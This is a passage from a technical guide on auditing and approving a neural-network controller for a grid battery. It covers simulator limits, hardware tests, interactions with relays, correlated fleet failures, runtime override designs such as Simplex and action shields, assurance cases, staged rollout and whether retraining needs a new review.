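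Many grid controllers have easier targets. Ordinary simulation can test for a failure rate of one in 10,000 disturbances if the simulator is accurate enough.

### What the simulator leaves out

Han and colleagues write that simulating a grid second by second allows detailed models and suits many kinds of stability problem, but takes a lot of computing and covers only the disturbances somebody chose. They also note that some learned measures of stability become invalid when the grid's layout changes, so the auditor should vary which lines are in service as well as how much power they carry.

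Protection settings are often left out. In comments to California ISO in August 2026, the utility PG&E questioned a proposed test for deciding which equipment needs a closer study of cascading. The test flags a line or transformer if its loading exceeds the lower of its relay's trip setting or 125% of its highest rating for 30 minutes or more. PG&E pointed out that the test does not cover relays that respond to something other than current alone, such as distance relays.

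A distance relay divides voltage by current. A low result usually means a nearby fault, but a heavily loaded line with a low voltage can produce one too. Suppose a relay trips when the result falls below 60% of its value at normal voltage and rated current. If the line carries 20% more than its rated current and the voltage has dropped to 70% of normal, the result is 0.7/1.2, or 58%, and the relay trips. A simulation that checks only whether the current exceeds 125% of the rating would leave the line in service, and the rest of the run would be wrong.

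Inverters can also behave in ways that the simulator does not include. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in Southern California caused a series of faults on high-voltage lines, and nearly 1,200 MW of solar generation stopped after one of them. NERC's investigation attributed about 700 MW of the loss to inverters that wrongly detected a large drop in frequency when the voltage was briefly distorted. Many grid simulators represent an inverter as a smooth source of power, without the detailed waveform, so they could not have reproduced this failure in any number of runs.

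Delays are easier to include, and leaving them out can reverse the result, as it would for the battery's two hand-written rules. An auditor who doesn't know the real delay should repeat the tests over the whole plausible range and do the same for other uncertain values. If the result changes within that range, somebody has to measure the value on site.

The auditor should also ask how well the simulator has matched the real grid. NERC's standard for this, MOD-033-3, covers the validation of both steady-state and dynamic models (Federal Register, 2026). FERC approved it in February 2026 as part of a wider effort on inverter-based equipment (Texas RE, *NERC Standards Development Update for FERC Order 901*, 2026). A related standard for planning studies, TPL-001-6, passed its final industry ballot in July and was awaiting a decision by NERC's board. A validated grid model helps, but it can still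 contain a poor model of the battery. It is also not enough for the simulator to match the real system on average, as the learned heating controller in Darmstadt showed.

### Testing real hardware and replaying real events

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real controller to a simulated grid. The simulator calculates voltages and currents many thousands of times a second and sends them to the controller as electrical signals or network messages. The controller sends back a command, which changes the simulated grid. A more elaborate version also includes the battery's real inverter, connected through a power amplifier.

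Tests with real hardware can reveal problems that do not appear when the network runs inside the simulator. The controller might take too long to compute a command, lose a message, or restart after a brief voltage dip. Engineers can also connect the real relay or RAS controller instead of relying on a model of it. The main drawback is that real hardware runs in real time. At one minute each, 30,000 runs take 500 hours, or about three weeks without a break. Auditors therefore usually find the difficult cases in software and repeat those on the hardware.

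Replaying recorded events tests the controller on real disturbances. The simplest method is to feed it the recorded measurements and examine its commands, but those commands cannot change the measurements. Suppose a recording shows 495 MW on the line while the battery was discharging at 40 MW under its old controller. If the new controller would have discharged at 100 MW, the line would have carried 525 MW, but the recording still shows 495 MW. A live trial in which the controller's commands are not carried out has the same limitation.

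The engineer can avoid this problem by removing the old battery's contribution from the recording. The battery's 40 MW output added 20 MW to the line, so the flow with the battery idle would have been 475 MW. The simulator then takes this idle flow as its input and adds the effect of the new network's actions. Before trusting the result, the engineer should run the old controller in the same way and check that the simulation reproduces the recording. If it doesn't, the simulator needs to be fixed first.

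Too few severe events are on record to estimate a failure rate. The developers may also have trained the controller on the best-known ones, in which case a good result on those is weak evidence. The auditor should ask which events the developers used and withhold a few others for testing.

### Testing the controller with other equipment

So far the battery has mostly been the only device that responds to the line. To test interactions, the auditor first lists everything that reads or affects the same quantities. Cassiadoro and colleagues provide a useful starting point in their summary of control-room systems, which includes automatic generation control, programs that dispatch reserves, and market software. They also found that these tools are not well correlated with one another, so staff have to look at each tool's output separately and draw their own conclusions. For the battery, the list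 might begin like this:

| Device or program | What it responds to | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| RAS on the neighbouring line | Line flow | Generation |
| Distance relay on the same line | Voltage and current | Disconnects the line |
| Automatic generation control | Frequency and exchanges with neighbouring grids | Generator output |
| Market software | Bids and expected line flows | Prices and schedules |
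| Operators switching shunt reactors | Voltage | Voltage |
| Load-shedding relays | Frequency | Demand |
| Other batteries | Price and frequency | Line flow, frequency and voltage |

Each entry should also include its settings and delay. The list should also cover shared inputs, because a fault in one price feed or clock can affect several devices at once.

The next step is to simulate these devices together, with their protection included. For example, a simple controller might hold the battery at 60 MW and cut its power by 20 MW per second while the measured flow is above 500 MW. The RAS trips a 300 MW generator once the true flow has been above 500 MW for two seconds, and this trip takes 60 MW off the line. At time zero another line fails, and the idle flow rises from 450 to 480 MW.

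| Seconds after the fault | Readings one second old: battery / line | Readings three seconds old: battery / line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 / 510 MW | 60 / 510 MW |
| 1 | 40 / 500 MW | 60 / 510 MW |
| 2 | 40 / 500 MW | 60 / 450 MW (the RAS has tripped the generator) |
| 3 | 40 / 500 MW | 40 / 440 MW |
| 4 | 40 / 500 MW | 20 / 430 MW |

With recent readings, the battery clears the overload by itself, and the grid loses 20 MW of supply. With old readings, the remedial action scheme (RAS) acts first. The battery, still receiving readings from before the RAS acted, then cuts its own power as well, so the grid loses 340 MW. If the RAS waited four seconds instead of two, the battery would clear the overload in time even with old readings. Both devices follow their rules in every case, so a test of either one alone would find nothing wrong.

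The auditor should therefore vary the order and timing of the responses, and include runs in which the RAS fails to act or acts without cause, since planning studies often assume that it works correctly. Five devices with four possible delays each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations for a single fault at each level of line flow. Falsification helps here too, because the program can search over the delays as well as the starting conditions.

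### RAND's simulations of many AI users

Interactions can also change as more companies adopt AI. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, simulated this on a model grid. They adapted an existing game with two kinds of operator. Generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators choose how much demand to take on. In each round the program picks one operator at random to revise its choice, unless a simulated communication failure has cut that operator off. The operator picks option a with probability

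Pr(a) = exp(T·u(a)) / sum of exp(T·u(a′)) over all available options a′

where u is the operator's payoff and T is a fixed number. Better options are more likely, but a poor choice is always possible. A single score for the whole grid combines the benefits of consumption, the costs of generation and a penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand. The best runs stayed close to zero.

The paper represents AI by changing one feature of this game at a time:

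| Assumed advantage of AI operators | What happened as adoption grew |
|---|---|
| They consider every option, while others consider only options close to their present one | More runs fell to a much lower score |
| They revise their choices more often | Scores settled at a stable level |
| They are half as likely to lose communication | Scores settled at a stable level |
| They choose the best option more reliably | Scores settled at a stable level |

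For each advantage, the researchers tried one, three, six, ten and twelve AI operators of each kind, and also six of only one kind. Each setting had 50 runs of 1,000 rounds.

In the first row of the table, the score improved slowly with a single AI operator of each kind and ended at about −15,000 on average. With a few more AI operators, the score improved faster and the grid stayed fairly stable. As the number grew further, the score rose faster still, but more runs then dropped towards a poor level. In the researchers' version of the original game, in which every operator could consider every option, that level was about −4.5 million, and no run that settled there recovered.

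Tapia and colleagues attribute this to the size of the possible mistakes. An operator with every option available occasionally makes a very bad choice, and the next operator may be the wrong kind to compensate or may not have enough room to. Operators with few options make small mistakes, which others can correct. When the researchers restricted the AI operators to options near their present one, the runs stayed stable and avoided the worst outcome, but they settled at about −970,000, considerably worse than the best runs.

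In a summary for general readers, RAND explains this somewhat differently, saying that operators without AI struggled to understand the others' unexpected moves. The working paper does not model this confusion, and in its account the operators without AI steadied the grid.

The study describes itself as exploratory. It could not fully reproduce the results of the original game, and its model has no overloaded lines or cascading failures. "AI" in the study means a longer list of options, and the mistakes come from the assumed element of chance, so no trained network was involved. The battery's network always gives the same command for the same readings, so its mistakes would repeat rather than occur at random. This may be better or worse, depending on how many copies of the network there are.

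The study supports testing at several levels of adoption, because a successful trial with one battery can give little idea of what happens with twelve.

### Twelve identical batteries

Suppose twelve of the hypothetical 100 MW batteries run the same neural network. Each is discharging at full power and has a 1% chance of wrongly dropping to zero in a given disturbance. The danger depends on whether they fail separately or together.

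| In one disturbance | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average power lost | 12 MW | 12 MW |
| Chance that at least one battery withdraws | 11.4% | 1% |
| Chance that at least two withdraw | 0.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all twelve withdraw | 10⁻²⁴ | 1% |

An audit that reported only the average loss would rate the two cases equally. When failures are independent, the grid often loses one battery and practically never loses all twelve, whereas a shared flaw causes it to lose 1,200 MW in one disturbance out of 100 and nothing in the other 99.

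In the 2022 final draft of its planning guidelines, California ISO said that a RAS should trip no more than 1,150 MW of generation, the output of one unit at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, in response to a single contingency. For multiple contingencies the limit was 1,400 MW. Both limits relate to the minimum reserves that the operator has historically had to carry. Twelve batteries, at 1,200 MW, would exceed the lower limit by 50 MW, while eleven would stay below it.

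These limits apply to generation that a RAS trips deliberately, so they would not prohibit the twelve batteries. But the grid has to replace the lost power in either case. The limits count each plant's maximum capacity under its connection agreement, whatever it is producing at the time. Even that figure can understate a battery's effect, because switching from full discharge to full charge changes the balance of supply and demand by twice the battery's capacity, or 2,400 MW for all twelve.

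The figures may change in October, when the board is due to vote on the revised planning standards. California ISO's issue paper proposed no new numbers, so an auditor should check the result of the vote before using either limit.

Real fleets fall between the two columns of the table. Engineers often use a simple model in which a fraction β of each device's failures is shared with all the others. If β is 5%, the chance of losing all twelve batteries in a disturbance is 0.05 × 1%, or one in 2,000. That is far closer to the result for a shared flaw than to the result for independent failures, even though 95% of each battery's failures are independent of the others.

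Buying different controllers reduces the risk less than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 programs that students had separately written from the same specification, and ran each on a million test cases. The programs were mostly very reliable, but several failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because some cases were difficult for everybody. Two networks trained in the same simulator with the same reward could likewise share a weakness. Butler and Finelli also objected that, at very low failure rates, confirming that two programs fail independently would itself take an impractical amount of testing.

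The auditor should therefore simulate all twelve batteries on one grid, give each the readings for its own location, and add faults that affect them all, such as a wrong price, a clock error or a bad software update. If the twelve copies of the controller receive nearly the same readings, testing each in the same 2,500 disturbances without a failure produces 30,000 clean records but only 2,500 independent tests. By the 3/n rule, that supports a failure rate below about one in 830, not one in 10,000.

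## Limiting the controller with simple protective logic

When neither proofs nor tests give enough confidence in a network, the owner can put a small piece of fixed code between it and the equipment, and the auditor can concentrate on that code. For the toy network, which broke the 20 MW rule at high prices, one line of code is enough:

if measured flow ≥ 480 MW: command = min(network's command, 20 MW)

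The earlier proof of the 500 MW limit then holds for any weights within the operating domain. The auditor no longer needs a verifier for this requirement, but has to check that the code always runs, that it receives the right reading and that nothing can bypass it.

### Four kinds of override

In the Simplex architecture, a runtime monitor watches the plant, and a simpler backup controller takes over when the plant is about to leave the conditions the backup can handle. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper and the idea of "using simplicity to control complexity" to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. Engineers first wanted the design for trying out new controllers and updating software on running equipment, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The backup only has to keep the plant safe or make it safe again, as *Assuring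 Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, so a backup that earns no money is acceptable for the battery.

An action shield checks each command before it reaches the equipment. In the version by Zhu and colleagues, the shield uses a model of the plant to predict the next state. If that state is in a region where they proved that a simple program keeps the plant safe, the shield lets the network's command through. Otherwise it uses the program's command for that step.

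A predictive safety filter looks several steps ahead and changes the command as little as possible. At each step it solves

minimise (u − u_network)²

over all commands u that can begin a safe plan. A safe plan stays within every limit and ends in a state from which the backup can keep the plant safe. If the network commands 100 MW and no safe plan begins with more than 35 MW, the filter sends 35 MW.

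An independent safety shutdown system has its own sensors, logic and valves or breakers, and operates regardless of the controller's commands. Fink and colleagues note that the process industry's standard does not cover neural networks in these systems. The learned component therefore has to stay outside them.

| Override | What it monitors | When it intervenes | What takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
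| Simplex | The plant's state, sometimes also the proposed command | Before the plant leaves the region that the backup can handle | The backup controller, until the monitor hands control back |
| Action shield | Each proposed command | The predicted next state is outside the proven region | A safe command for that step |
| Predictive safety filter | The command and a forecast of several steps | No safe plan begins with that command | The nearest command that begins one |
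| Independent shutdown | A few physical quantities | A measurement crosses a fixed limit | A fixed action, such as closing a fuel valve |

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) recommends Simplex for small real-time computers, because safety filters can switch rapidly back and forth, and monitors that calculate reachable states need a lot of computation.

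### The condition that makes an override sound

An override is sound if it lets the learned controller act only in states from which the backup can still keep the plant safe. It is not enough for the present state to be safe, since a car that has not hit anything yet may already be going too fast to stop in time.

The aviation version of this condition is in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards organisation ASTM:

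coverage = (D_R1 ∪ D_R2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

Each D_R is the set of operating points where one backup can keep the aircraft safe, and each D_M is the set where one monitor can detect trouble. The designer may use the system only at points covered by both a backup and a monitor.

The formula alone is slightly too permissive. Suppose one monitor starts full charging when the line is overloaded, but at some voltage the only safe response is to discharge, which a second backup can do. The formula counts that point as covered, although the monitor would start the wrong backup. Nagarajan and colleagues rule this out in their text by requiring a monitor that triggers a suitable backup.

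ASTM also distinguishes between the limit that the system must never cross and the threshold at which the backup starts. The distance between them has to allow for everything that can happen before the backup takes effect.

### The handover point for the battery

Suppose the owner wants to run the invented battery on a more stressed grid, where the idle flow can rise by 10 MW per second instead of 5 and can reach 550 MW. The 20 MW cap no longer protects the line, because the idle flow can exceed 500 MW by itself. The battery now needs a backup that moves it towards full charging at 20 MW per second, which lowers the line flow by 10 MW per second.

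Until the backup takes effect, the network may still be raising the battery's power at the maximum rate. That adds 10 MW per second to the line, and the rest of the grid adds another 10, so the flow can rise by 20 MW per second. The takeover needs three seconds: up to one before the next measurement, one before the monitor receives it, and one before the inverter responds. The highest possible handover point is therefore

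500 − 20 × 3 = 440 MW

Once the backup acts, it cancels even the grid's fastest rise in flow, and the flow stays at or below 500 MW. If readings can be off by up to 5 MW, the monitor has to trigger at a measured 435 MW.

An extra sensor delay lowers the handover point by 20 MW per second:

| Extra delay | Total takeover time | Highest safe handover point | Peak flow if the threshold stays at 440 MW |
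|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 seconds | 440 MW | 500 MW |
| 1 second | 4 seconds | 420 MW | 520 MW |
| 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 400 MW | 540 MW |

Waiting for a second high reading to avoid false alarms also adds one second and 20 MW. If the delay varies, the monitor should check each reading's time stamp and hand over when the reading is too old.

The flow threshold is still not enough. If the battery is already full, the backup can only reduce the battery's power to zero, and an idle flow of 550 MW would overload the line. If such a peak can last half an hour, the backup needs 50 MWh of free capacity, so the monitor must also hand over before free capacity falls below that level.

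This protection can be expensive. With an idle flow of 450 MW, which is ordinary in the earlier examples, the line is already above the fixed threshold of 440 MW, so the network may never get control. A threshold that depends on the battery's power recovers some of the lost trading. At full discharge, the network can't increase the flow further, and the flow can then rise by only 10 MW per second, so the threshold is 470 MW. With an idle flow of 415 MW, the fixed threshold limits the battery to 50 MW of discharge, while the adjusted one allows the full 100 MW. ASTM permits such moving thresholds but warns that they may be imprecise and need an extra margin.

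### Overrides on aircraft

Automatic ground collision avoidance on the US Air Force's F-16s is an example of this design. The pilot stays in control until the aircraft is about to hit the ground. An autopilot then performs a recovery manoeuvre and returns control when the flight path is clear. Here the pilot is the part that nobody can fully verify. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that the system contains no machine learning, so its record supports the architecture but gives no evidence about neural networks.

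ASTM first published its standard, written mainly for unmanned aircraft, in 2017, and still listed the 2021 edition as active in March 2026. Designers have to measure every delay from the sensor to the completed recovery, prevent harmful jumps when control changes hands, and ensure that exactly one source always commands the equipment. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor, switch and backup need the level of assurance that the network's function requires. If a failure of that function could be catastrophic, all three have to meet the highest level. The override reduces the amount of code that needs this assurance but does not lower the level required.

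Learned controllers have flown with human backups. In 2022 and 2023 the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA let AI agents fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, and eventually dogfight against human pilots. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, DARPA's programme manager says that the two pilots on board never had to take control from the AI during the run-up to the dogfights. The early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and the team added one before live flights.

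The magazine counts 21 missions before the dogfights, while Edwards Air Force Base counts 21 test flights in total. By the same calculation as for clean simulation runs, 21 flights without a takeover are still compatible with a rate of one takeover in about eight flights. The calculation assumes an unchanged system, but the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the programme. The pilots' record also does not show how often any automatic limits intervened.

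Other tests have deliberately created situations in which the override had to act. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a collision avoidance demonstration in which a neural network and a conventional planner each proposed a route. Software from the aerospace company Collins predicted where each route would lead and where the other aircraft would go, then chose one of the routes. The team also tried it with an intentionally defective network. A verifier separately found a real fault in the collision avoidance network, which did not turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum distance. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* reports an earlier demonstration with a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, in which the override kept the system safe despite defects in the network.

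*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) plans something similar for formation flying. Both the network and a scripted controller fly the tests of collision avoidance and of the boundary the aircraft must not cross. The scripted tests are valuable because a good network may rarely trigger the override. In the NASA flight tests that Ancel (2024) describes, the monitoring software also runs independently of the unverified autopilot, and either the software or a pilot can start the emergency action.

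### Intervention rates and performance

Buildings are an easier case because their temperature changes slowly. If a room warms by 2 °C per hour, it warms by less than 0.2 °C during a five-minute takeover. The backup can be as simple as the old fixed setpoint. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give conventional values of 20 °C in winter and 24 °C in summer. The heating network in Darmstadt had a similar fallback. Published intervention rates from working buildings and process plants are hard to find, and the more detailed figures come from simulation.

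Zhu and colleagues tested shields on 15 simulated control tasks, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. In seven of them, including data-centre cooling, the network never broke its safety rule and the shield never intervened. These are the results for five of the tasks:

| Task | Failures of the network alone | Shield interventions | Steps to settle: shielded network / simple program alone | Extra computing time |
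|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling | 0 | 0 | 14.6 / 40.1 | 4.7% |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 44.2 / 58.6 | 9.7% |
| Pole on a cart | 47 | 1,799 | 681.3 / 1,912.6 | 5.6% |
| Platoon of eight cars | 40 | 1,080 | 38.5 / 55.4 | 6.1% |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 693.5 / 1,135.3 | 21.3% |

Even for the oscillator, the shield intervened in under 2% of the five million steps. The shielded network settled faster than the simple program in all 15 tasks, a good reason to keep the network. But the comparison doesn't show how much the shield reduces the network's performance. The shield's model also matched the simulated plant. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) warns that in practice, modelling errors can make even formally verified controllers unsafe.

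### How overrides fail

A monitor can rely on the same faulty sensor as the network. If the flow reading freezes at 430 MW, the network may keep discharging the battery while the monitor detects no fault. The best remedy is a second sensor with its own power supply and communication link. ASTM also requires consistency checks between measurements. If the battery has increased its power by 40 MW and the flow reading has not changed for several seconds, the reading is suspect. This check would miss a sensor that responds normally but always reads 60 MW too low, so it can't fully replace the second sensor.

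Switching repeatedly between two controllers at the wrong moments can destabilise the plant, even if each controller is stable on its own. If the monitor returns control to the network as soon as the flow drops below 440 MW, the network may immediately raise the flow again, and the battery's output then swings up and down for as long as the line is busy. The usual remedy is to set a lower threshold for returning control and add a waiting time. If the monitor returns control only after the flow has stayed below 400 MW for 60 seconds, the backup can take over at most about once a minute. This leaves the network less time to trade, and the auditor still has to test the transition in both directions.

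The takeover itself can cause a cascade if it happens at many batteries at once. Twelve batteries switching from full discharge to full charge cause a 2,400 MW swing, even when each backup is protecting its line correctly. Giving each battery a different threshold helps when the flow rises slowly. But if the thresholds are 5 MW apart, a flow rising by 20 MW per second passes all twelve in less than three seconds.

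The handover point also changes. If all twelve batteries affect the same line equally, the flow can rise by 130 MW per second, so a three-second takeover requires handover at 110 MW. Limiting the fleet's combined increase in power to 20 MW per second works better, because it returns the handover point to 440 MW. ASTM's standard covers several overrides only if their outputs are independent, meaning that they do not compete to send the same command. The twelve batteries formally meet this condition, since each commands only its own inverter, but they can still cause a cascade through the grid.

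Disconnection is a poor backup for many systems. If the battery is charging at 100 MW while the line carries 470 MW, an override that disconnects the battery raises the flow to 520 MW. An aircraft can't switch itself off in flight, so ASTM allows a "fail functional" backup, which keeps the equipment working at a lower level of performance. For the battery, the backup could hold its power steady or continue charging, depending on which limit is at risk. Disconnection is probably the safest response to a fire inside the battery, though, so the owner has to choose a safe state for each hazard.

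Frequent interventions can hide a bad controller. In the platoon of eight cars, the network often took another unsafe action right after a correction, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the high number of interventions mainly to the networks. Even an override that rarely fails can't make up for this. One that fails once in 1,000 uses would leave the plant unprotected about once a century if the network needed it ten times a year, but three or four times a year if the network needed it ten times a day. ASTM tells designers not to substitute an override for good design of the complex function.

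The owner should count how often the shield intervenes and take the network out of service if the rate exceeds a set limit. A rising rate can also mean that the plant has changed. In one test, Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier than in training, and the shield intervened almost nine times per run.

The monitor may also become too complex to audit. The battery needs monitors for line flow, voltage and charge, and these can conflict. For example, the battery should charge when a line is overloaded but charge less when voltage is low. Someone then has to write a priority rule, which ASTM requires when monitors can conflict. Nagarajan and colleagues leave the details of how to choose between several monitors and backups to further research. Each extra yes-or-no monitor also doubles the number of combinations of results that a reviewer has to check.

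More detailed monitoring can also bring little benefit. On a simulated driving task, Zhu and colleagues allowed a more complicated formula for the boundary of the safe region. The shield intervened 4% less often, but its extra computing time rose from 7% to 27%. For the battery, it makes sense for the override to handle only the fast hazards that the network can cause, and to leave the others to existing relays. The auditor then has to confirm that those relays cover them.

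### Checklist for the override

| Subject | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Recoverable states | Proof or tests that the backup keeps the plant safe from every state at the threshold, including with a full or empty battery |
| Timing | The longest takeover time on the real hardware, including the slowest readings |
| Sensor faults | Tests with frozen, late, missing and plausible but wrong readings |
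| Bad commands | Tests in which a scripted controller gives the worst possible commands |
| Return of control | The threshold and waiting time, with tests near the limit |
| Other equipment | Simulations in which all the overrides in a fleet trigger together, with relays and remedial action schemes included |
| Separation | Tests showing that the monitor and backup still work when the network's software crashes, stalls or updates |
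| Records | The time, readings and reason for each intervention, and the rate at which the network goes out of service |
| Restart | A written procedure that staff have practised |

The records must also identify the controller that issued each command. CISA advises owners to log the AI under an identity distinct from those of ordinary machines and users.

### What remains to be shown about the network

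If the override is sound, the auditor doesn't have to prove that the network protects the line. But the network still controls the battery below the handover point, where it might switch between full discharge and full charge every ten seconds. The line would stay within its limit, but the switching would wear out the battery and disturb the local voltage. The auditor therefore has to test every requirement that the override does not enforce. Evidence that the network is unlikely to break the line limit is still useful, because the override would have to act less often with such a network.

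The owner also needs to know how often the network triggers the override in realistic conditions and how much it earns with the override active. The backup may be in control on the busy days when trading is most profitable. If the network earns €5 million a year in simulation without the override and €1 million with it, the owner may do better with the simple tree.

ASTM lists easier upgrades of the complex function as one benefit of this architecture, since the proof for the override does not depend on the network's weights. Retraining can change how often the override intervenes, so the owner has to measure that rate again each time.

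## Deciding on approval and keeping it valid after changes

Once the proofs, tests and override are ready, somebody has to decide whether the controller may run. This decision is usually based on an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its author starts with one claim, divides it into smaller claims until each can be supported by a piece of evidence, and lists the argument's assumptions. British law has required offshore oil and gas operators to write such cases since the 1990s, following the 1988 Piper Alpha platform fire, which killed 167 people.

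### A case for the invented battery

Suppose the owner has retrained the battery's network until it passes the verifier checks, and has added the fixed cap of 20 MW at measured flows of 480 MW or more. The claim could then be that one battery, running the files with the recorded fingerprints, will not push the neighbouring line above 500 MW while conditions stay within the operating domain.

| Requirement | Evidence | What the evidence assumes |
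|---|---|---|
| The output is between −100 and +100 MW | A review of the fixed code that cuts off larger values | The code processes every command |
| Export does not increase as the measured flow rises above 480 MW | Proofs from two verifiers | The weights and pre-processing in service match the audited files |
| A change of up to 5 MW in the flow reading changes the output by at most 10 MW | Proofs from two verifiers | The same, and rounding errors smaller than the margin in the proof |
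| The line never carries more than 500 MW | The hand proof based on the cap, simulation, and tests on the real hardware | Readings are at most one second old and within 5 MW; the idle flow is at most 490 MW and rises by at most 5 MW per second; each megawatt from the battery adds half a megawatt to the line |

No verifier can prove the assumptions in the last row. Engineers can measure some of them, for example by timing the readings on site for a month. The limit on the idle flow is a forecast about the grid, so the case should specify who checks it and how often.

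### How a reviewer attacks the case

The reviewer looks for a way the claim, or the decision based on it, could be wrong even if all the evidence is true. The reviewer should not belong to the team that wrote the case.

This case has a fault because its sensitivity proof, though correct, covers only the network's request, while the battery follows the capped command. Suppose the network requests 100 MW at measured flows of both 478 and 482 MW. The cap allows the first request but cuts the second to 20 MW, so a 4 MW sensor error changes the battery's command by 80 MW. The sloping cap considered earlier as a repair solves this, because a 5 MW error moves the cap by only 10 MW.

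Next, the reviewer might ask how the battery detects that it has left its operating domain. One condition of that domain is that all neighbouring lines are in service, but none of the network's five readings shows whether they are. The owner therefore needs a separate signal from the circuit breakers and a backup controller that takes over when a line opens. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* warns that AI could make erratic decisions in an emergency that its training data barely represent. The battery's assurance case may also not apply in such an emergency.

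Evidence can also look more independent than it is. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 disturbances, and their failures are independent, both will fail once in a million. But if they share a flow meter that gives a wrong reading once in 1,000 disturbances, both could fail as often as once in 1,000, which is a thousand times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

The list of hazards included voltage and the battery's charge, but none of the four requirements covers either. The claim about the line can still hold, but approval to trade requires claims about these two hazards as well, even if the only evidence for them is that existing relays are sufficient. The claim also covers just one battery, so an owner with twelve needs a new case for the fleet.

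RAND also objects that there might be no way to understand an AI's reasoning or fix the problem after a harmful decision. The cap enforces the line limit whatever the network's reasons are, so the objection doesn't apply to that limit, but it still applies to the commands that the cap lets through.

People who already believe a system is safe tend to write weak safety cases. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that those responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years. They had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Counting the open and unclassified hazards is a quick first check on any safety case.

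### When to refuse approval

The reviewer should refuse approval, however high the expected income, if a counterexample inside the operating domain remains and no override covers it. The same applies if the verifier returns "unknown" for a proof the claim depends on, if nobody can check an essential assumption, if the backup is untested, or if the owner can't show which version of the network is running.

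Refusing approval also means giving up the controller's benefits. RAND researchers modelled one very cold week in Europe and found that AI control of heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and reduced average costs by around 10%. Automatic control of wind turbines produced almost no savings. Because the benefits vary so much, approvers have reason to ask for an estimate for the particular plant, compared with what an established technology would achieve there.

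A refusal can be partial. The owner could start with export limited to 20 MW at all times, which protects the line within the operating domain whatever the network outputs.

### Introducing the battery in stages

In the first stage, the network runs in shadow, like the hotel valve controller, while the existing controller operates the battery. The owner then widens the network's limits step by step. The numbers in this plan are invented, like the battery:

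| Stage | Limits on power | Highest line flow if the network and cap both fail | Condition for advancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | No authority | Does not depend on the network | 100 disturbances without a broken requirement or a reading more than one second old |
| Narrow | ±20 MW | 500 MW | 100 more, with the measured line flow within 5 MW of the simulated flow |
| Wider | ±50 MW | 515 MW | 100 more, with no more cap interventions than the simulation predicted |
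| Full | ±100 MW | 540 MW | None |

At 200 disturbances a year, each of the first three stages takes six months. These stages can expose frequent failures, but even 300 disturbances without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about one in 100, and only if nobody changes the network during that time. The case therefore still depends on the proofs and the cap to address rare failures.

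The plan should also say when to return the network to shadow mode. This should happen immediately if a line flow exceeds 500 MW within the operating domain or if a command is based on an old reading. For cap interventions, the owner needs a threshold that will rarely be crossed by chance. If the simulation predicts four a month and they occur independently, ten or more will occur by chance in about 0.8% of months, or once in ten years. Ten in a month is therefore a reasonable trigger for taking the network out of service and investigating.

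Under this plan, an owner who retrained the network every three months to keep up with prices would never leave the shadow stage, because each new version would restart the count. So the owner would have a strong reason to argue that retraining is a minor change.

### Does retraining need a new review?

NERC's standard for remedial action schemes, PRC-012-2, probably doesn't apply to the battery, but it offers a model for answering this. It requires a new review of every "functionally modified" scheme, and NERC counts five kinds of change as functional modifications:

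- Changes to the conditions the scheme monitors.
- Changes to the actions it takes.
- Changes to its hardware beyond in-kind replacement.
- Changes to its logic beyond correcting existing errors.
- Changes to its redundancy.

The owner has a case for leaving retraining off this list. The new network has the same inputs, output and code, and only 449 numbers have changed. NERC already exempts changes to a threshold alone, such as lowering a scheme's arming flow from 500 to 450 MW. Retraining to remove a counterexample also looks like correcting an error. If every correction had to wait up to four months for a review, a known fault could stay in service for that long.

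An engineer who lowers the arming level from 500 to 450 MW knows exactly what will change, because the scheme will now also arm between those two levels. Retraining a network, however, can change its command for any set of readings. NERC treats replacing an old relay with a microprocessor relay as an in-kind replacement if the new relay uses only the same functions, and as a functional modification if engineers use it to add logic. Nobody can tell by inspecting the weights whether a retrained network has only the same functions. NERC also lets reviewers examine just the proposed modification, with a summary of the rest, but a retrained network has no separate modification to examine.

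The reviewer's side is stronger, so retraining should count as a modification unless the owner can show how little has changed. A verifier can help by comparing the two networks. Suppose it proves that for every set of readings in the operating domain,

|new command − old command| ≤ 2 MW

If a 5 MW sensor error changed the old network's command by at most 6 MW, it changes the new one's by at most 2 + 6 + 2 = 10 MW, and the sensitivity requirement still holds. If the old network only met the limit of 10 MW exactly, the same sum gives a bound of 14 MW, and the auditor has to repeat the proof. Proof that the old network met the direction requirement does not show that the new one does. For example, the old network might command 10 MW at flows of both 485 and 490 MW, and the new one 9 MW and then 11 MW. Both new commands are within 2 MW of the old ones, but export now rises with the flow.

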